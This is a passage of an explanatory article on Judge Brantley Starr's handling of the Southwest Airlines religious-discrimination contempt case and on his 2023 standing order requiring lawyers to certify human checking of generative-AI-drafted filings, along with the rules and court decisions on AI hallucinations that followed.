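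Carter won her practice claim because Southwest had not persuaded the jury that accommodating her would be an undue hardship. Starr had told jurors that this meant more than minimal expense or disruption to the business, which was essentially the Fifth Circuit's rule at the time. In 2023 the Supreme Court made the test harder for employers in *Groff v. DeJoy*, requiring them to show substantial increased costs. Southwest asked for a new trial to present evidence on the new test. Clement refused because the airline had already lost under the easier one.

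The union did worse, partly because it had not filed the post-trial motion needed to challenge the strength of the evidence, so the appeals judges had no power to consider that argument. But Southwest won outright on the Railway Labor Act. Clement held that an employee in Carter's position cannot sue her employer under the act without showing hostility to unions, and that Carter should have made her retaliation argument in arbitration. Starr had accepted in May 2022 that she had an implied right to sue.

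The injunction was overturned because it was vague and too broad. It was vague because an order not to discriminate requires little more than obeying the law, and whether an accommodation is reasonable depends on the facts of each request. It was too broad because Starr had extended it to every flight attendant, although Carter was the only plaintiff.

### Why the training was punishment

The appeals court agreed with Starr that Southwest was in contempt. Clement accepted his distinction between the two verbs and called the airline's wording a "bad-faith, semantic attempt" to avoid responsibility. The dispute was over what sanctions Starr could impose.

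Civil contempt must either push a party to obey or compensate the other side. A person jailed for civil contempt can get out by obeying. Criminal contempt punishes past defiance, so a judge can impose it only with the protections of a criminal case, such as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Southwest had argued to Starr that the training was a criminal sanction because the airline could do nothing to avoid it.

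Starr replied that this test matters for fines and jail, which punish as well as coerce. He argued that training is coercive by nature because people who understand the law are better able to follow it. But Southwest had already offered to reissue the notice with "may not," though it had not promised to mention Title VII. Starr's order required the three lawyers to complete eight hours of training even if the new notice was fully correct.

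Clement treated the training as punishment for several reasons. The lawyers had played no part in firing Carter, and no trial evidence suggested that they were hostile to her or her religion. The course would cover subjects unrelated to Title VII, and less intrusive remedies were available. Starr had stressed that Southwest acted willfully, which matters in criminal contempt but hardly at all in civil contempt. He had also spoken of vindicating the policies of Title VII, which is a public aim rather than relief for Carter.

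Clement also wrote that courts order legal training only as a punishment. The cases Carter cited did concern penalties under Rule 11, the federal rule that makes whoever signs a court filing responsible for its contents. But Starr had also cited two trial-court decisions, from Louisiana and Oregon, that he described as using training in civil contempt, and Clement did not discuss them. Her statement may be too broad, though her objections to this particular course do not depend on it.

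### From the rehearing to August 2026

In the May opinion, Clement upheld the finding of contempt but vacated the whole contempt order, leaving it unclear whether Southwest was still in contempt. On October 15, 2025, the panel withdrew that opinion and issued a new one. No judge had asked for a vote on rehearing the case before the full court. In the new opinion, Clement affirmed the contempt finding, vacated only the sanctions and sent the case back for a new sanction, which had to be remedial and the least restrictive way to get substantial compliance. Southwest therefore remained in contempt, as Bloomberg Law's *Southwest Needs New Sanction After Religious Liberty Course Axed* (2025) reported.

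In April 2026 Carter asked the trial court for additional remedies in the sanctions dispute. Later that month her lawyers announced that she had received almost $1 million in damages from the case, according to the National Right to Work Foundation's *Jury ruled TWU union and Southwest Airlines violated federal law* (2026).

On August 18 a federal judge in Texas ordered Southwest to send flight attendants a statement that it may not discriminate based on religion. Sending the statement would end the contempt, according to *Southwest's Religious Bias Memo To End Contempt Flap* (Gurrieri, 2026). The order came three years and eight months after the original e-mail.

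That month the trial court also replaced the injunction with one that bars Southwest from "proactively searching for, relying on, or using" Carter's religious statements, including her posts about abortion, in any future discipline. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Why employers shouldn't mine employees' social media accounts* (2026) quotes this wording and calls it the judge's narrowed version, without naming the judge. The new injunction protects one employee and forbids specific acts, so it largely meets the Fifth Circuit's two objections. It also applies before any firing, since the airline may not go looking for the posts.

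### His writing and his advice to lawyers

Starr writes informally for a judge, with contractions, short sentences and jokes. He opened his December 2022 opinion in *Carter v. Trans. Workers Union of Am., Local 556* (2022) with the line "Bags fly free with Southwest," and added that free speech had not flown at all. In the contempt order, he imagined Adam assuring God that he does not eat from the forbidden tree, with an apple core at his feet. He then had the monster in *The Lord of the Rings* answer Gandalf's "You shall not pass" with "I do not pass" as it strolled by. Both jokes explain the legal point so that a flight attendant could follow it. He is harsher elsewhere, calling one of Southwest's arguments "asinine." *Judge Rules that Southwest Failed to Follow His Order* (2023), an Associated Press report in Claims Journal, called the contempt order "blistering."

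His handling of the notice fits his advice to lawyers to argue from the plain text. He looked up "may," "do," "does" and "tolerate" in a dictionary and based much of the contempt finding on the definitions. He was also unimpressed when Southwest's witnesses testified that they knew federal law overrides company policy. He replied that the airline had refused to admit this until it sensed his skepticism, and called the change a "gallows conversion."

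Clement used similar humor when she reviewed Starr's work. She wrote that Southwest was asking for "a mulligan," a golfer's free second shot, when it requested a new trial, and she concluded that Starr's injunction "cannot fly."

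## What did he require of lawyers who use generative AI, and why?

On May 30, 2023, Starr posted a standing order, which applied to every case before him. It required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Generative AI includes programs such as ChatGPT that write text in response to a request. Starr has since dropped the requirement because his district adopted its own rule.

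### Where the order came from

Steven Schwartz, who represented Roberto Mata in a New York personal injury suit against the airline Avianca, used ChatGPT for legal research. A brief filed for Mata cited six court decisions that did not exist, Legal Dive reported. The brief listed Patrick Higginbotham, a real Fifth Circuit judge, on the panel for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Fifth Circuit Chief Judge Elrod (2026) called *Mata v. Avianca* the first high-profile incident of its kind in the federal courts. The New York Times reported the incident on May 27, three days before Starr acted.

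Starr said that the New York case had not influenced him and that he had started drafting the requirement during a panel on AI at a Fifth Circuit conference, according to Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*. Many commentators had assumed that the case prompted it. At the conference, the panelists had shown how AI programs invent cases, and Starr first considered banning AI from his courtroom, according to FindLaw's *Federal Judge Fights the Use of Artificial Intelligence in His Courtroom*.

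Reports give different dates for Starr's order. Fox Business' *Texas judge says no AI in courtroom unless lawyers certify it* gives a Tuesday, which was May 30, while Courthouse News gives Wednesday. The law firm Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?* gives June 2, but it quotes a revised version. Akin Gump's *Federal Courtrooms Start Mandating Disclosure Regarding the Use of AI* (2023), another law firm's note, had already quoted the revision on May 31. So May 30 is the best date for the original, and Starr seems to have reworded it within about a day.

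Starr's order was the first known standing order on generative AI by an American federal judge. Reuters wrote that it "appears to be a first for the federal courts," in a report quoted in Slashdot's *US Judge Orders Lawyers To Sign AI Pledge*. The earliest dated entry in EDRM's *Repository of Judicial Standing Orders Including AI Segments*, a list kept by an electronic-discovery organization, is a May 31 order by Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of Chicago, which refers to Starr's. Some entries have no date, so the list alone doesn't prove that Starr's order came first.

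### How the certificate worked

The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy preserved the original text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*. The revision changed who had to sign, and when:

| | First wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | All attorneys | All attorneys and people representing themselves |
| When | No stated time | With the notice of appearance, which tells the court who is acting in the case |
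| What the certificate covers | "The filing," which AI either did or did not draft | "Any filing" in the case, including future ones |
| The check | A human "checked" the AI text | A human "will" check it |

Under the revision, lawyers did not have to file a new certificate with every brief. But instead of certifying work they had finished, they were making a promise about work they might not do for months, which is easier to forget.

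Under either wording, the person checking had to use "print reporters or traditional legal databases." Reporters are bound volumes of court decisions. Starr did not say what counted as a traditional database. His template (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, 2023) extended the check to quotations, citations, paraphrases and legal analysis.

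Starr would strike, or disregard, any filing from someone who had not filed the certificate. For false content, he relied on Rule 11, which already makes the person who signs a filing responsible for it "regardless of whether" AI drafted the text. A later template from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refers to "applicable rules of attorney discipline" instead of Rule 11, probably because Rule 11 is a rule of civil procedure and Starr also hears criminal cases.

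Anyone who thought a platform accurate and reliable enough for legal briefing could ask permission to rely on it and "explain why." Starr did not specify how accurate a platform had to be.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for a paragraph arguing that her client sued in time. The paragraph cites two cases and quotes the first. She looks up the first case in Westlaw, a paid database of court decisions, and finds it, but it doesn't contain the quoted sentence. The second case is also real, but the court ruled the other way. She cuts the quotation, replaces the second case with one that supports her argument, and files the brief.

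She has complied. Neither Starr nor her opponent learns that a chatbot wrote the first draft, because the template lets her sign the whole either-or sentence without indicating which half applies. Having a second chatbot check the first one's work would not have been enough. She would have risked sanctions under Rule 11 if she had left the false quotation in. Even if she had checked everything and the brief was accurate, Starr would have struck it if she had not filed the certificate.

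### Invented cases and missing oaths

Starr gave two reasons for the order. One was that the systems "make stuff up—even quotes and citations," a failure known as hallucination. Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown, both of the University of Waterloo, and the retired federal judge Paul Grimm explained the cause in a 2023 *Judicature* article, *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* A language model picks likely words based on patterns in its training text, so it can produce a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. The three described asking ChatGPT 3.5 for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog and getting a Texas Supreme Court case about medical malpractice.

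This is a good reason to require a human check, because looking up a case exposes this kind of error. It is also consistent with Starr's approval of AI for uses such as form divorces, discovery requests and predicting questions at oral argument, where an invented precedent would usually do less harm than in a brief.

His other reason was that lawyers swear an oath to set aside their prejudices, uphold the law and represent their clients, but the people who program AI do not. In Starr's view, the systems therefore "hold no allegiance to any client" or to the law. He called this a problem of "reliability or bias" but gave no example of biased output.

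Chris Williams of the legal news site Above the Law replied that the programmers behind Westlaw and its rival Lexis never swore an oath either. If Westlaw turned up a case that another court had overturned long ago, Williams argued, everyone would blame the lawyer who failed to read it. The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine finds what a court wrote while a chatbot writes the argument itself, but it does point to a gap in Starr's reasoning. He offered permission on grounds of accuracy and reliability alone, though even a perfectly accurate program would have sworn no oath. Looking up the citations also won't necessarily reveal that the program left out a stronger argument. The missing oath is a good reason to hold a human signer responsible, but Rule 11 already did that.

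Starr gave a more modest explanation in an interview the day after the order. "We're at least putting lawyers on notice," he said, that "they can't just trust those databases." He also said he might sanction lawyers who relied on AI without verifying its output.

### Did courts need it?

Casady (2023) reported in *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* that Texas lawyers mostly welcomed the order. But one of them, David Coale, pointed out that Rule 11 already covered what had happened in New York. Grossman, Grimm and Brown made the same objection more forcefully. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites a case without confirming that it exists has not made that inquiry. They argued that if the threat of Rule 11 sanctions does not deter such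 a lawyer, one judge's order is unlikely to.

The best reply is that lawyers cannot guard against a danger they don't know about. Chad Ruback, a Dallas appellate lawyer, told Casady that he first heard of AI hallucinations through the New York case. The certificate was a useful warning for people like him, though it would matter less once everyone knew of the problem. Starr accepted this in April 2024, when he told a conference of judges and lawyers that he could revoke the order if people became more aware of the flaws, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Judge Open to Undoing AI Order If Flaws Become Well Known* (2024).

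Grossman, Grimm and Brown also worried about the cost and confusion of each judge writing a different order. They preferred court-wide rules adopted after public comment, while Coale wanted a national standard. The three also noted that people without lawyers often cannot use the paid databases lawyers rely on. This made it harder for them to do the check, which Starr's revision required of them as well as lawyers.

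Another difficulty is detecting AI text. Williams wrote of judges trying to spot it, "They'll never know." Software is not much help, since Grossman, Grimm and Brown cited an experiment in which a detector wrongly flagged writing by students who were not native English speakers. But a judge can discover that a cited case does not exist without proving that AI wrote the paragraph citing it. In *Fletcher*, Elrod's court listed 16 fabricated quotations in a lawyer's brief, questioned her about them and concluded from her answers that AI had drafted much or all of it. A lawyer who uses AI and makes no errors will probably escape notice, but she has not misled anyone about the law.

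The hardest objection to answer is that the databases themselves now include AI. Grossman, Grimm and Brown raised this in 2023, and it has become more serious since. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that research tools that look up legal sources before answering still hallucinate 17 to 33 percent of the time. The lawyer in *Fletcher* blamed publicly available versions of cases for her errors, and two of the sources she named turned out to be generative AI products. A check against a "traditional" database works only if the lawyer reads the decision itself, not an AI summary of it.

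A related problem is deciding what counts as use. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* quotes the lawyer Carolyn Elefant, who asked in a comment on a similar proposal whether a lawyer "uses" AI if she considers its suggested wording and rejects it. Starr's order was clearer than most on this because it covered only language that AI had drafted.

### The judges who followed

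Fuentes required parties who used AI for research or drafting to name the tool and explain how they had used it. In June 2023 Judge Michael Baylson of Pennsylvania went further and required parties to disclose the use of any artificial intelligence, not just generative AI. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade was more concerned about secrecy, and required parties to certify that using the program had not exposed confidential business information. These judges all wanted to know whether a party had used AI, which Starr's template did not reveal.

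Matthew Kacsmaryk, another judge in the Northern District of Texas, posted an almost word-for-word copy of the revised order, including the passage about oaths, on his court web page.

The Fifth Circuit proposed a rule like Starr's for its own appeals. Filers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it, according to King & Spalding's *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024). Lawyers called the proposal unnecessary and ambiguous, and a Texas federal judge also opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). On June 10, 2024, the court announced that it would not adopt the rule. It warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit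 Won't Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024).

### The rule that replaced the certificate

On the same day, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas adopted its own rule. *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) sets out Local Civil Rule 7.2(f), which took effect on September 3, 2024. Anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, under a set heading, and the judge may ask which parts were prepared with it. Anyone who files a brief without the disclosure certifies that generative AI was not used to prepare any part of it. A parallel rule covers criminal cases.

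Under the local rule, the lawyer with the chatbot paragraph would now have to disclose that she used a chatbot. The rule does not require her to check anything, so that duty comes from Rule 11 and her professional obligations. The local rule is also narrower than Starr's order, which covered every filing. In December 2024 a federal judge held that the local rule applies to briefs and not to complaints, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024).

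In October 2025, Judge Ed Kinkeade sanctioned a Dallas lawyer, Javier Perez, for breaking the disclosure rule and Rule 11, although the case did not involve fake citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025). Magistrate Judge David Horan took a lighter approach than Starr's original one. His May 2025 standing order in *Willis v. U.S. Bank National Association* (Horan, 2025) added no AI duties beyond the local rule but warned at length that Rule 11 applies to unverified AI research.

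Starr no longer requires his certificate. On his requirements page at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, as of October 2026, he attributes the change to the new local rules. In April 2024 he had suggested a different reason, growing awareness.

### False citations since 2023

Courts now receive many more false citations than when Starr wrote about platforms "in their current states," even though the ChatGPT of early 2023 is long out of date. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, tracks decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. His database held about 712 decisions worldwide in December 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,398 by May 2026.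 The total reached 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology company Vaquill (2026).

These figures include many people without lawyers, and they do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with help from AI. More use and closer scrutiny would raise the count even if the tools were improving. The figures also cannot show whether orders like Starr's prevented some mistakes.

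The errors have also become harder to spot. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. Confirming that a case exists will not catch those, but the fuller check in Starr's template would. Elrod wrote that ignorance of the risks, if it was ever an excuse, "is certainly no longer so," and fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* $2,500.
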